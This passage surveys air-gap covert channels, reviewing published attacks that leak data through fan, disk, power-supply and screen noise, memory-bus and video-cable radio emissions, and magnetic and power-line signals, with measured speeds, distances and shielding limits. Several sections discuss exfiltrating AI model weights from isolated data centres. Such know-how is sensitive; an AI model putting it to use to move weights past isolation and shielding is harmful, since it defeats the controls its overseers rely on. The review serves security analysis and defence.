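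A fan's main tone comes from its blades passing the fixed parts around them. The frequency equals the number of blades times the number of turns per second, so a seven-blade fan turning 1,000 times a minute hums at about 117 Hz. In *Fansmitter*, Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016) sent data by switching a desktop computer's processor fan between two speeds, and recorded the change in pitch with a phone. The data rate was 15 bits per minute at one metre and 10 at four and eight metres, in a laboratory with seven workstations and the air conditioning on.

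Transmission is slow because the fan takes a second or more to change speed. A 256-bit key would take 17 to 26 minutes to send, not counting the bits that mark the start of each packet. The researchers report that they sent keys and passwords this way, but the recordings in the paper contain only eight bits each, and the paper gives no error rates for them. People can also hear the tones, although to avoid notice, malware could wait until the office is empty or use two low pitches close together. The malware also needs access to the computer's hardware controls to set the fan's speed.

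Hard disks can send data faster than fans. An arm swings a magnetic head across spinning platters to find data, and each swing makes a faint noise. In *DiskFiltration*, Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016) kept the arm moving to send a 1 and left it still to send a 0. In quiet places, a phone could receive about 3 bit/s with almost no errors. The maximum distance was two metres, but the paper doesn't report reaching the top speed at that distance. In the recording from two metres, each bit lasted one or two seconds.

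The disk signal was hard to detect across the recording's full frequency range, where it was only 1.5 dB above the noise. In the best narrow band it was 12 dB above the noise, so the receiver used only that band. Other programs' use of the disk caused short bursts of interference but didn't block the channel.

Power supplies can carry more data than fans or disks. They convert mains electricity by switching current on and off many thousands of times a second, which makes the coils in their transformers vibrate and their ceramic capacitors flex. The switching pattern, and so the sound, depends on how much power the processor draws. *POWER-SUPPLaY* (Guri, 2020) describes a program that alternated between heavy work and idling, and controlled the sound well enough to play part of "Happy Birthday". The program needs no special permissions and only computes, so security software has little to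 detect.

A phone received 60 bit/s at 0.6 metres from one computer and 20 bit/s at two metres from another, both without errors. The signal from a third computer reached six metres at 5 bit/s, with 1.2% of the bits wrong. The paper's headline figure of 50 bit/s at five metres goes well beyond these measurements, and at that rate a tenth of the bits were wrong at just one metre.

An LCD screen contains coils and capacitors too, and white pixels need more power than black ones. In *PIXHELL Attack*, Guri (2024) displayed patterns of black and white stripes that made these parts vibrate at a chosen pitch. The sound from four screens was 13 to 27 dB above the noise at two metres and speeds of 5 to 20 bit/s. Guri reports no error rates.

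Anybody looking at the screen would see the stripes, so malware could transmit at night or dim the pattern until the screen looks switched off. But dimming also weakens the signal. On three screens, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 33–37 dB at full brightness to 4–6 dB at the darkest setting.

Guri lists other channels that use graphics-card fans, CD drives and inkjet printers. In AiR-ViBeR, another of the laboratory's attacks, a fan shakes the surface under the computer. A phone's motion sensor detects the vibration, so a phone with its microphone removed could still receive the signal.

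| Source of the sound | Receiver | Measured rates and distances |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop speaker (acoustic mesh) | Laptop microphone | 20 bit/s at 19.7 m, or at 8.2 m with pure ultrasound |
| Speaker (MOSQUITO) | Speaker without an amplifier | 166 bit/s at 3 m; 10 bit/s at 4–9 m |
| Fan (Fansmitter) | Phone | 0.25 bit/s at 1 m; 0.17 bit/s at 4–8 m |
| Hard-disk arm (DiskFiltration) | Phone | 3 bit/s at an unstated distance; slower at 2 m |
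| Power supply (POWER-SUPPLaY) | Phone | 60 bit/s at 0.6 m; 20 bit/s at 2 m; 5 bit/s at 6 m |
| LCD screen (PIXHELL) | Phone or laptop | 5–20 bit/s at 2 m |

### Why sound is slow

Much of the slowness comes from the need to stay inaudible. In *On Acoustic Covert Channels Between Air-Gapped Systems*, Carrara and Adams (2015) achieved just over 140 bit/s between 20 and 20.5 kHz. Using the audible range as well raised the speed to more than 6.7 kbit/s, with error rates below 15%. Malware could use that range when nobody is there to hear it, in what Carrara and Adams call an overnight attack. Even if 15% of the bits were wrong, ideal error correction could still deliver about 2.6 kbit/s of correct data, or roughly 9 megabytes in an eight-hour night, which is ample for keys, passwords and documents. The attack requires real speakers, so an audio gap prevents it.

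An inaudible signal has much less bandwidth. A phone that takes 44,100 sound samples a second can't record anything above 22.05 kHz, half its sampling rate, which leaves only about 4 kHz above the 18 kHz limit of most adults' hearing. Equipment also performs badly at these frequencies. In the MOSQUITO tests, Guri and colleagues used the Shannon–Hartley formula to calculate capacities of 1,200 to 1,800 bit/s at audible frequencies but mostly 300 to 600 bit/s above 18 kHz.

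Those figures appear to apply to each 100 Hz slice of the spectrum. If so, a speaker that spread its power evenly over all 60 slices between 18 and 24 kHz could transmit very roughly 1 to 6 kbit/s. The measured 166 bit/s would then be far below the physical limit, and a better-designed transmitter might send data several times faster with the same hardware.

Echoes are one reason the simple designs fall short. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so an echo whose path is 3.4 metres longer than the direct one arrives 10 milliseconds late. At 166 bit/s each bit lasts 6 milliseconds, so the echo overlaps the bits that follow. At 20 bit/s a bit lasts 50 milliseconds, so most of the echo arrives while the same bit is still playing. The same extra distance delays a radio wave by only about 11 billionths of a second.

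Speakers also emit high-pitched sound in a narrow beam. A speaker starts to concentrate its output straight ahead when the wavelength is about the width of its cone, which for a 10 cm cone happens at roughly 3,400 Hz. At 18 kHz the wavelength is under 2 cm, so a microphone off to one side receives a much weaker signal. This affects headphones less because their cones are smaller.

Background noise interferes more with audible channels than with ultrasonic ones. Music and speech have very little energy above 18 kHz, so they barely disturb an ultrasonic link. Fans and disk arms produce audible sound, so conversation, ventilation and other machines in the room can interfere with their signals.

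### Noise in a server hall

No published test has tried any of the covert channels above in a working server hall, which contains thousands of fans. The closest evidence comes from POWER-SUPPLaY, which included measurements of an IBM server with twelve processor cores. With the phone only 20 cm away, the server's signal was 10 to 20 dB above the noise, compared with 30 to 35 dB for the better desktop computers. Guri left the server out of the data-transmission tests, so the speeds above come from other machines.

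By a rough calculation, louder surroundings would greatly reduce the rate at which a disk can leak data. The best band in the disk experiment was about 50 Hz wide and had a signal-to-noise ratio of 12 dB very close to the drive, which gives a theoretical capacity of about 200 bit/s. If the noise in that band were 30 dB higher, the capacity would drop to about 1 bit/s. A patient attacker might still get a key out at that speed, but only with a near-ideal receiver right next to the disk.

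Noise can also protect against side channels. Researchers have recovered RSA encryption keys from the sound of a running computer, and *Acoustic cryptanalysis* mentions strong noise across a wide range of frequencies as a possible remedy, though unpleasant for people nearby. A server hall already has this kind of noise.

Fan noise can reveal how much power servers are using, because busy servers run their fans harder. In *Why Some Like It Loud*, Islam, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied data centres in which several customers share the power supply. An attacker who wants to overload the supply needs to know when the other customers are drawing the most power. The researchers could separate the mixed fan noise and detect more than half of the opportunities for such an attack. *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power* (2020) describes a neural network that sorts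 power use into four levels from recordings of a server room.

Estimating load is much easier than receiving a file, because an eavesdropper who needs only one fact every few minutes can average out a lot of noise. Malware could use the same effect to send data by alternating a server between heavy and light load, so that the server's own controls change the fan speed. The malware would not need access to the fan controls, but it would probably send data even more slowly than Fansmitter because the chips must first heat up or cool down.

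Changes in hardware remove some of these channels. Solid-state drives eliminate the disk-arm channel because they have no moving parts and make virtually no noise. When DiskFiltration appeared, hard disks still outsold them by 416 million to 154 million a year. Liquid cooling can replace processor fans. In 2016, Guri and colleagues suggested it as a remedy for Fansmitter but considered it impractical for wide use. It removes the fan channel only if the server has no other fans that software can control.

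Neither change affects the capacitors and transformers in the power supply. Liquid cooling might even make their sound easier to record, because a hall with fewer fans is quieter.

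## Radio: memory buses, phone frequencies and video cables

Radio waves pass through brick, concrete and plastic, so a closed door that blocks light and muffles sound does little to stop them. Radio can also carry data much faster than sound can, because the voltage on a computer's internal wires can switch hundreds of millions of times a second.

### Why a fast-switching wire is an antenna

A steady current in a wire produces a steady magnetic field, and no energy travels away. When the current changes, the magnetic field changes too, producing a changing electric field. That in turn produces a changing magnetic field, and part of the energy leaves the wire as a radio wave. Broadcasters use this effect on purpose, but it occurs in any wire whose current changes.

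How well a wire radiates depends on its length compared with the wavelength of the signal. A wire about a quarter of a wavelength long makes a good antenna. An ordinary high-definition screen receives 60 pictures a second, each 2,200 pixels wide and 1,125 high counting the hidden pixels at the edges, which makes 148.5 million pixels a second. A radio wave at 148.5 MHz is about two metres long, so half a metre of cable is enough, and most video cables are longer than that. Computer memory often runs at about 800 MHz or faster. A quarter of a wavelength at 800 MHz is just over 9 cm, similar to the length of the metal tracks between a desktop computer's processor and its memory.

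Digital signals jump abruptly between two voltages, so they contain multiples of their basic frequency, called harmonics, as well as the basic frequency. A cable that carries pixels at 148.5 MHz therefore also radiates at 297 MHz, 445.5 MHz and so on. In *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured usable emissions from video cables from 10 to 1,000 MHz, a range that includes FM radio, television and some mobile-phone bands.

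Manufacturers try to reduce these emissions, mainly to avoid disturbing other radio equipment. They wrap cables in metal foil or braid, and they send a signal down two wires with opposite voltages so that the two fields nearly cancel. Van Eck found in 1985 that a machine that meets the limits on interference can still reveal its data.

Software controls how often the processor uses the memory and which colours the graphics card sends to the screen. Both affect the currents in the wires, so malware can indirectly control the radio signals that the wires unintentionally emit. Software usually can't change the clocks that set the basic frequencies.

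### Soft Tempest and AirHopper

Van Eck could receive only what a display happened to radiate. Kuhn and Anderson's *Soft Tempest* (1998) discussed ways for software to control that radiation. Malicious code could encode stolen data in a computer's radio emissions, and its author could trade range against the cost of the receiver and the risk of discovery. The paper also suggested that a trusted program could protect sensitive text by displaying it in fonts that minimize the radiation.

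The basic method is to display a picture that makes the video cable emit the desired signal. The cable carries each row of the picture pixel by pixel. Evenly spaced black and white stripes along a row make the voltage rise and fall at a steady rate, and the cable radiates at the matching frequency. Wider stripes give a lower frequency. Sun and colleagues mention a later program, Tempest for Eliza, whose pictures made a monitor cable play music on an AM radio less than five metres away.

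*AirHopper* (Guri, Kedma and colleagues, 2014) used a receiver that employees already carry, the FM radio in some mobile phones. Malware on the isolated computer made the video cable transmit audio tones in the FM band, and malware on a nearby phone turned the tones back into data. At distances of one to seven metres, the phone received 13 to 60 bytes a second, or about 100 to 480 bit/s. The researchers describe this as the first attack designed for phones to receive maliciously crafted radio signals.

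AirHopper requires the attacker to infect both the computer and the phone, and the phone must have a working FM radio. As with Soft Tempest, anybody looking at the screen can also see a pattern of stripes. Later work on video cables dealt with both problems, but researchers first found a transmitter that doesn't involve the screen.

### Memory traffic as a radio signal

A computer's processor exchanges data with its memory over a memory bus, a set of parallel tracks on the circuit board. When many of these tracks change voltage together, they radiate more strongly. Any program can cause this by reading or writing a lot of data, so the malware needs no special permissions.

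In *GSMem*, Guri, Kachlon and colleagues (2015) used radio emissions from the memory bus to transmit at frequencies near those of GSM mobile phones, since the memory of many computers ran at similar frequencies. Coordinated memory traffic raised the emission over a wide band around the memory's clock frequency. The malware created traffic to send a 1 and paused to send a 0, and the receiver measured the signal's strength in that band.

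The researchers received the signal in two ways:

- A mobile phone worked at up to about 5.5 metres. According to Sun and colleagues, the attacker had to modify the firmware of the phone's baseband, the part that handles mobile signals. Ordinary apps don't have access to the raw signal, so this is much harder than installing one.
- A dedicated receiver, which the researchers call affordable, worked at more than 30 metres.

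Sun and colleagues list GSMem's speed as 100 to 1,000 bit/s. Guri's group reported that only 0.087% of the bits were wrong at the top speed. They measured this with a software-defined radio, a receiver that does its tuning and decoding in software, so the result is little evidence of what the phone could do.

In *BitJabber* (2020), Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos tested GSMem's technique and got worse results than *GSMem* reported. At 1,000 bit/s, 4.7% of the bits they received were wrong, even with the antenna close to the computer. They suggest that their cheaper receiver and the radio noise in a normal office explain the difference. When they moved the receiver behind a concrete wall, 38% of the bits were wrong on one computer (guessing would get 50% wrong) and 5.5% on another.

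Zhan and colleagues then showed that the same memory bus could carry data much faster. Their main obstacle was spread-spectrum clocking, a common technique that varies the clock frequency slightly to spread its radio energy over a wider band. Manufacturers use it to meet interference rules, but it also makes the signal weaker at any one frequency and so harder to find in the noise.

But the wobble repeats in a regular pattern, so the receiver can measure the pattern, average it over many repetitions and then reverse it. This gathers the signal back into a narrow band and spreads out the background noise, which didn't have the wobble. Both effects improve the signal-to-noise ratio.

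The cleaner signal allowed a better form of modulation. If a program uses the memory at a steady pace, say 2.86 million times a second, extra peaks appear 2.86 MHz above and below the clock frequency. A slower pace brings the peaks closer to the clock frequency, so the receiver can recognise the pace from their position. With eight different paces, each signal carries three bits. The computer could send 100,000 signals a second, or 300 kbit/s, with fewer than 1% of the bits wrong.

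This record was set with the antenna close to the computer, where reception was best. In a second test, the computer stood half a metre from a concrete wall 15 cm thick, with the receiver in the next room. Zhan and colleagues used only two paces, so the speed was 100 kbit/s, and fewer than 0.5% of the bits were wrong. They could detect a usable signal up to about three metres from computers in metal cases. When the case had a glass side panel, as some gaming computers have, they received strong signals more than eight metres away.

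All the measurements came from two models of Dell desktop computer. The older model gave better results, partly because it emitted a stronger signal and its case blocked less of it. The researchers also found a strong signal of unknown origin near the newer model's memory frequency, but much less noise near the older model's. A memory channel's performance can therefore vary considerably with the computer and its surroundings.

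Guri (2024), in *RAMBO*, returned to the memory bus with three desktop computers and a software-defined radio. The results show how speed and distance trade off:

| Speed | Longest distance tested successfully | Wrong bits at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bit/s | 7 m | 0% |
| 200 bit/s | 4.5 m (two of the three computers) | 3–4% |
| 1,000 bit/s | 3 m | 2–4% |

The bit error rate was usually above 5% at 5,000 bit/s and faster. The signal-to-noise ratio fell by 22 dB, from 30 dB at one metre to 8 dB at seven metres, while the inverse-square law predicts a drop of about 17 dB. Extrapolating from the short-range measurements with that law would therefore overestimate the range.

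Neither RAMBO's speed nor its range is close to a physical limit. RAMBO is newer than BitJabber, but its top speed is 300 times slower. It used simple on-off modulation with Manchester encoding, and Guri treats spread-spectrum clocking as an obstacle, whereas Zhan and colleagues reversed it in BitJabber. RAMBO reached further than BitJabber, but Sun and colleagues list another memory channel, EMLoRa, that reached 40 to 137 metres by slowing to between 1.25 and 14 bit/s.

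Guri also ran RAMBO inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others. Data centres often use virtual machines to separate customers. The error rate stayed below 1%, so a virtual machine doesn't block the signal. But Guri warns that a heavy workload on the host computer, or memory traffic from another virtual machine, might interrupt the transmission.

Yu, Fu and colleagues, who also study memory emissions, argue that earlier demonstrations are less convincing because they relied on ideal radio conditions and a fixed arrangement of equipment. The first criticism is only partly fair to BitJabber, which Zhan and colleagues tested in an ordinary office with other electronics nearby. The second applies to nearly all of these experiments. The researchers knew where the computer was and could put the antenna wherever reception was best, while an attacker may have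 to leave a receiver in a bag or behind a wall and hope that nobody moves the computer.

### Video cables and LoRa receivers

Video cables are longer than the tracks on a circuit board and usually run outside the computer's metal case, which makes them better antennas. Malware can also control their signals more precisely, because it can choose the colour of every pixel sent down the cable, whereas it can only make the memory bus busier or quieter.

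Sun and colleagues compare the graphics hardware and video cable to a radio transmitter. The pixels are the digital signal, the graphics hardware turns them into voltages, and the cable acts as the antenna. Unlike a real transmitter, this one has no filter or amplifier, so its signal is weak and spread across many frequencies. But the signal is accurate enough to imitate those of an existing radio standard.

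They chose the LoRa standard, short for "long range", which connects low-power devices such as environmental sensors and pet trackers. LoRa sends data as chirps, tones that slide steadily across a band of frequencies. The receiver can detect very weak signals because it uses the chirp's known shape to add up its energy over its full duration, while random noise mostly averages out.

Using LoRa could remove one of the attacker's main difficulties, placing a receiver near the target. LoRa gateways, which forward data over the internet, are common in cities and on industrial sites, and some are open to anyone. An attacker might therefore collect stolen data through someone else's gateway without visiting the site. However, the experiments used receivers that the researchers set up themselves, so they show that ordinary LoRa equipment can decode the signal, but not that a stranger's gateway would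 forward it.

Sun and colleagues report two headline results, a speed of 21.6 kbit/s and a distance of 87.5 metres, which came from different settings:

- The fastest setting delivered 21.6 kbit/s at 10 metres in an office. With an HDMI cable, it still delivered about 21 kbit/s at 40 metres, the full length of the room.
- The setting that reached 87.5 metres outdoors has a top speed of about 1,160 bit/s. The researchers measured that speed only indoors, at up to 40 metres.
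- With a cheap software-defined radio and signals that didn't have to follow the LoRa standard, the range grew to 112 metres for an HDMI cable and 132 metres for an older VGA cable. The speed fell to about 180 bit/s.

The maximum distances come from a lenient test. The cable repeatedly sent a message of only 24 bits, and the researchers recorded the furthest point at which at least one copy arrived intact. A 256-bit key would need eleven such messages.

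Longer messages are less reliable because the cable stops carrying pixels for about two-thirds of a millisecond between pictures, and this gap damages any chirp it interrupts. At the fastest setting, every message of up to 360 bits arrived at a distance of 20 metres, but none of 400 bits did, because messages of that length did not fit into one picture. At the long-range setting, reception dropped sharply once messages exceeded 40 bits. Malware can split a file into short messages, but each needs its own opening pattern, which takes extra time.

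The researchers also detected the signal through walls, at 15 metres behind a 30 cm exterior concrete wall and at 10 metres behind two 25 cm interior walls. Behind the two interior walls, the signal was close to the weakest that the LoRa receivers had decoded in the distance tests. All the cables had metal shielding, and the signal varied little between brands of cable and display. The method also worked with projectors and a television.

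The malware hides the pattern by turning off the display panel while the cable stays active. Anyone who returns to the desk sees a black screen, as if the computer were on standby. The malware can send data only when nobody is using the computer, such as at night or during a lunch break.

### TrojPix

In *TrojPix* (USENIX Security 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found a way to send data while an ordinary picture stays on the screen. An HDMI cable carries each colour value as a pattern of ten bits. Two shades that look identical can have very different patterns, which make the voltage switch at different moments and so produce different radio emissions. When the researchers changed only the last bit of the blue value in some areas of the screen, an oscilloscope could pick up the difference.

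TrojPix groups pixels into short runs and makes a tiny change in a run to send a 1. For greater range, it makes one row slightly brighter and the next slightly darker. The eye blends neighbouring rows, so the changes cancel out visually, but their radio effects add up. When 50 volunteers compared the screen before and during transmission, none reported a difference. In another mode, TrojPix shows a black screen that imitates standby. In either mode, it stops as soon as somebody moves the mouse or otherwise uses the computer. It runs without administrator rights.

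The receiver was a laboratory-grade software-defined radio with a directional antenna and an amplifier. Most tests were at 20 metres with a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The researchers tried 15 cables and 12 monitors from nine manufacturers. On average, about 99% of the raw bits were correct, and error correction removed the remaining errors in all of these tests. Three other working monitors within half a metre of the target made almost no difference.

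The paper's best-known figures come from separate tests. The attack reached its peak speed of 8.1 Mbit/s at 20 metres, with the receiver taking 20 million samples a second. The speed rose almost in proportion to the sampling rate, from 1.8 Mbit/s at 5 million samples a second. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy at each sampling rate separately from maximum speed, so the 99% accuracy may not apply at 8.1 Mbit/s.

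The file transfers are better evidence of what an attacker could do. At 10 metres, the researchers sent pieces of a text collection ranging from 10 kB to 10 MB. The largest arrived without errors in 41.6 seconds, a speed of about 2 Mbit/s. Files of 100 kB and 1 MB transferred at similar speeds, which suggests that the connection was stable. These speeds are still only a quarter of the peak. The usual sampling rate of 10 million samples a second allowed at most 3.8 Mbit/s, and error correction presumably took up some of that.

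At 120 metres, 91% of the raw bits were correct. If the errors were random, ideal error correction could still deliver useful data at a little over half the raw speed, but the researchers don't report a speed or a file transfer at that distance. They then moved the receiver further away outdoors, up to 208 metres, where they could still recover one complete packet that passed its error check. This shows that some data can travel that far, but it doesn't show how often packets arrive or how fast.

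With the antenna 10 metres from the computer, a concrete wall 30 cm thick reduced the share of correct bits only from 99.96% to 99.14%. Extra shielding had more effect. The researchers wrapped the already shielded cables in aluminium tape, copper mesh, a ferrite sheet or a nickel-iron alloy. Copper mesh worked best, but 91% of the bits still arrived correctly at 20 metres, the same accuracy as at 120 metres without it. Wrapping the cable is much less thorough than putting the whole computer in a closed metal enclosure (a Faraday cage) or replacing the copper cable with an optical fibre.

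All these tests used screens of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels or less. Links fast enough for 4K video at 60 frames per second normally scramble the data, which complicates the relation between colours and emissions. The scrambling follows a published rule, so malware might be able to allow for it, but Zhang and colleagues leave other types of video link and faster refresh rates to future work.

### What the newer results changed

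| Transmitter | Receiver | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video cable (AirHopper) | Phone with FM radio | 100–480 bit/s | 1–7 m |
| Memory bus (GSMem) | Phone with altered firmware, or dedicated receiver | 100–1,000 bit/s | 5.5 m (phone); over 30 m (dedicated), but not at every speed |
| Memory bus (BitJabber) | Software-defined radio | 300 kbit/s | Antenna close to the computer |
| Memory bus (BitJabber) | Software-defined radio | 100 kbit/s | Next room, through 15 cm of concrete |
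| Memory bus (RAMBO) | Software-defined radio | 1,000 bit/s; 100 bit/s | 3 m; 7 m |
| Video cable (TEMPEST-LoRa) | Ordinary LoRa receiver | 21.6 kbit/s | 10 m |
| Video cable (TEMPEST-LoRa) | Software-defined radio | About 180 bit/s | 112–132 m at most |
| Video cable (TrojPix) | Software-defined radio | 8.1 Mbit/s (peak) | 20 m |
| Video cable (TrojPix) | Software-defined radio | 2 Mbit/s (10 MB file) | 10 m |

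Zhang and colleagues calculate that TrojPix is 27 times as fast as the previous record holder, BitJabber, which reached 300 kbit/s. This understates the improvement, because BitJabber's antenna was right next to the computer. At 20 metres, the closest earlier result is TEMPEST-LoRa's 21.5 kbit/s, and TrojPix's peak rate is more than 370 times that.

Much of the gain comes from bandwidth. A LoRa signal is at most 500 kHz wide, while the TrojPix receiver sampled a band many megahertz wide. TrojPix's data rate is probably still far below the theoretical limit. At 20 metres, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 15.5 dB. If the signal filled the 10 MHz that the receiver normally sampled, the Shannon–Hartley formula would allow about 50 Mbit/s, compared with the 3.8 Mbit/s the researchers achieved at that setting.

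TrojPix's improvement in range is smaller than the 138% that Zhang and colleagues report. They compare their 208 metres with TEMPEST-LoRa's 87.5 metres, but Sun and colleagues reached 132 metres with a software-defined radio, the kind of receiver TrojPix used, and they list 137 metres for EMLoRa. Against those figures, the increase is between 50% and 60%.

The extra speed makes little difference for stealing encryption keys, since AirHopper could already send a 256-bit key in a few seconds, but it matters for model weights. At TrojPix's peak speed, sending the 560 billion bits of a 70-billion-parameter model would take less than a day, compared with about three weeks at BitJabber's record speed.

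### Servers without monitors

TrojPix and TEMPEST-LoRa both need a computer that is sending video through a cable. Servers in a data hall normally have no monitor, because administrators manage them over the network, and the processors that run large AI models generally have no video socket. Most servers do have a basic video output for emergencies, and some racks contain a shared screen that technicians can connect to any machine. A cable left attached to such a screen might work as a transmitter, but none of these experiments tested this. They also didn't test an empty video socket, which lacks the cable that emits most of the signal.

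The memory bus is the nearest equivalent that every server has. BitJabber and RAMBO ran only on desktop computers, and the signal from a server could be stronger or weaker. Guri notes that faster and wider memory buses can emit more, and servers usually have more memory channels than desktops. But servers sit in metal cases inside metal racks, and the case alone made a large difference to BitJabber's range.

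A data hall also contains hundreds or thousands of similar machines whose memory runs at nearly the same frequency, so their emissions would fall in the band where the receiver has to listen. Other programs on the infected server would also interfere, since Zhan and colleagues expect irregular memory traffic to disturb their channel. Malware could wait for a quiet period, but AI servers are expensive and their owners try to keep them busy.

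Model weights also often sit in a different kind of memory. Many AI processors have high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the chip, connected by wires only millimetres long, which are poor antennas at the frequencies in these experiments. This may not protect the weights, because malware on the server's main processor could copy them into ordinary memory and use that memory's bus to transmit them.

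Zhang and colleagues argue that any connection that produces fast binary signals could in principle act as a programmable radio source. Guri's laboratory has already sent data by radio from Ethernet cables and from the SATA cables that connect disk drives. AI servers also use copper cables that carry data much faster than HDMI. But these fast links generally scramble their data to spread out its radio energy, so software has less direct control over their voltages than over those in a video cable. None of the experiments described here tested these links as transmitters.

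The fastest memory-bus result, 300 kbit/s with an antenna beside a desktop computer, is therefore a better starting point for estimating a server's transmission rate than TrojPix's 8.1 Mbit/s, and even that may be too high in a noisy data hall. But an attacker doesn't have to transmit from the server that holds the weights. Engineers' workstations have monitors and video cables, and if a workstation is on the same isolated network, malware could copy the weights to it and transmit from there. The speed of the theft would then also depend on how much data the internal network lets a single workstation copy.

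## Magnetic fields, power lines and heat: channels that radio shielding may miss

A Faraday cage, a closed metal enclosure, blocks nearly all the radio signals from memory buses and video cables. It is far less effective against slowly changing magnetic fields. The cable that powers a computer inside the cage can also carry a signal out.

### Skin depth

Metal blocks radio because electrons can move through it. A changing magnetic field drives currents in the metal, and those currents produce a field that opposes the change. The faster the field changes, the less of it gets through. A steady field drives no current, so a compass still works inside a Faraday cage.

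The skin depth is the thickness of metal that reduces the field to about 37% of its strength. Guo, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Through-metal Communication System for Sensors in Metallic Pipes*, give the formula:

δ = √(2 / (2πf · μ · σ))

- δ is the skin depth in metres.
- f is the frequency in hertz.
- μ is the metal's permeability, which describes how strongly it responds to a magnetic field.
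- σ is the metal's electrical conductivity.

Each further skin depth reduces the remaining field to 37% of its strength. Skin depth is inversely proportional to the square root of frequency, so a frequency 100 times lower gives a skin depth ten times greater.

The table compares 800 MHz, a typical memory-bus frequency, with 20 Hz, for a copper sheet 1 mm thick.

| | 800 MHz | 20 Hz |
|---|---|---|
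| Skin depth in copper | 0.0023 mm | 15 mm |
| Thickness of the sheet in skin depths | About 430 | 0.07 |
| Share of the field that gets through | Practically none | About 93% |

Radio at 800 MHz escapes a copper box only through its seams and openings, but the copper hardly weakens magnetic fields at 20 Hz. A closed box shields somewhat better than a flat sheet because currents can circulate all the way around it. Even so, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) calculated in *ODINI* that closed metal boxes with walls 0.5 to 3 mm thick weaken fields below 50 Hz by at most 5 dB, leaving more than half the field strength. Steel and special magnetic alloys shield better at low frequencies because they have a higher permeability than copper.

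Low frequencies also make the channel slow because they leave little bandwidth. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, a signal below 50 Hz can carry at most about 330 bit/s, compared with about 67 Mbit/s for a radio signal 10 MHz wide.

This limit also applies to equipment designed to send data through metal. Guo and colleagues, who wanted to get sensor readings out of sealed pipes, calculated that signals above 3.7 kHz would be too weak for their receiver after passing through an aluminium wall 7 mm thick. Doubling the thickness would cut the maximum frequency to a quarter. They sent 500 bit/s over 3.4 cm, with 1% of the bits wrong, using a pair of coils 95 mm across and an amplifier that could deliver more than 10 watts.

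### Magnetic signals from a processor

Malware can use the wires that carry current to a computer's processor as a weak coil. The processor draws more current when it is busy, so malware can strengthen and weaken the magnetic field around those wires by starting and stopping calculations. This needs no special permissions and works even from inside a virtual machine.

Almost none of this energy leaves as a radio wave. At 20 Hz a quarter of a wavelength is 3,750 km, so nothing in a computer is long enough to be a useful antenna. The receiver has to pick up the magnetic field instead, and the field's strength falls with the cube of the distance. Doubling the distance cuts the signal's power to 1/64, compared with 1/4 for a radio wave in open space.

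Summaries of ODINI, including MIRI's, give its performance as 40 bit/s through a Faraday cage at 1.5 metres. That combines results from separate tests:

- At 40 bit/s, the transmission was free of errors only within about 5 cm of the computer. At 20 cm, 20% to 30% of the bits were wrong.
- At 1 bit/s, a server's signal arrived without errors at 1 metre, and a desktop computer's with 10% of the bits wrong.
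- The figure of 1.5 metres is the greatest distance at which the sensor detected the server's field. The researchers also show a recording of 21 bits sent over that distance at 5 bit/s. This is hard to reconcile with their main error test, in which 20% of the server's bits were wrong at 1.2 metres and only 1 bit/s.
- In the cage test, a desktop computer inside the cage produced a steady 4.7 Hz signal, and a sensor 1 metre away measured it at 4.8 dB above the noise. This shows that the field gets through, but Guri and colleagues report no data rate for it.

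They suggest that more sensitive sensors would extend the range. But because the field weakens with the cube of distance, a sensor ten times as sensitive would reach only about twice as far. In a shielded room, a computer's distance from the wall may therefore protect it better than the metal in the wall. An attacker would probably have to hide the receiver inside the room, or just behind a wall that the computer stands against.

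A phone can also be the receiver, because nearly every phone has a magnetic sensor for its compass. The sensor doesn't count as a communication device, so it keeps working in airplane mode, and an app needs only basic permissions to read it. In *MAGNETO*, Guri, Daidakulov and Elovici (2018) tested a Samsung Galaxy S4 next to a desktop computer.

The usual summary of MAGNETO, that it sent 5 bit/s to a phone in a Faraday bag 12.5 cm away, also combines separate results. The phone received 5 bit/s without errors only within 3 cm of the computer. At 10 cm the error-free speed was 0.2 bit/s, and at 12.5 cm a tenth of the bits were wrong even at that speed. The researchers tested the Faraday bag at 7 cm, where it lowered the signal-to-noise ratio only from 7.2 to 5.6 dB.

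A phone in a radio-shielding bag can't transmit the data it receives, so the attacker's app would have to store the data until the owner takes the phone out. The phone must also lie almost against the computer for several minutes, which is plausible on a desk but unlikely beside a server.

Running other tasks on the same processor weakens the signal. Heavy calculation lowered the signal-to-noise ratio at the phone from 9.0 to 3.4 dB. ODINI's dedicated sensor was less affected at 20 cm, where the ratio stayed above 30 dB under every workload.

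### Reading the power cable

The changes in current that produce the magnetic field also travel back through the computer's power supply and into the building's wiring. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) measured these changes with a probe that clamps around a cable without cutting it. The malware loaded the processor in two rhythms, one for 0 and one for 1, and the receiver compared the strength of the two resulting frequencies.

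They measured at two points. The first was the cable that feeds the computer:

- A desktop computer sent 1,000 bit/s without errors.
- A server sent 100 bit/s without errors and 200 bit/s with about 1% of the bits wrong. At 500 bit/s, 26% were wrong.
- A Raspberry Pi, a very small low-power computer, managed only about 10 bit/s, with nearly 5% of the bits wrong.

The second point was the electrical panel that supplies the whole floor. There the desktop computer sent 3 bit/s without errors and 10 bit/s with 4.2% of the bits wrong. Each panel test sent a 200-bit sequence three times, so "without errors" means no errors in only 600 bits.

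Guri and colleagues attribute the hundredfold drop in speed mainly to noise, because the panel carries current for every computer, lamp and television on the circuit. But the signal was also much weaker at the panel, at about 0.3 milliamps compared with about 20 on the computer's own cable. Distance along the wire matters little, since signals at these frequencies lose only about 10 dB per kilometre.

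The researchers also suggest that using eight frequencies instead of two would raise the top speed to 4,000 bit/s. Their own formulas give 3,000 bit/s and a signal 35 kHz wide, but their receiver could record only up to 24 kHz. They report no error rates for this version, so 1,000 bit/s remains the best measured result.

Malware running in a virtual machine also could not produce signals above 7 kHz, because the software that manages the virtual machine kept interrupting it. The panel had the least noise at higher frequencies, so malware in a virtual machine would probably do worse at the panel than the desktop computer did. In a separate experiment on an enterprise server rack, a virtual machine could signal through the rack's power use at 1 bit/s or more.

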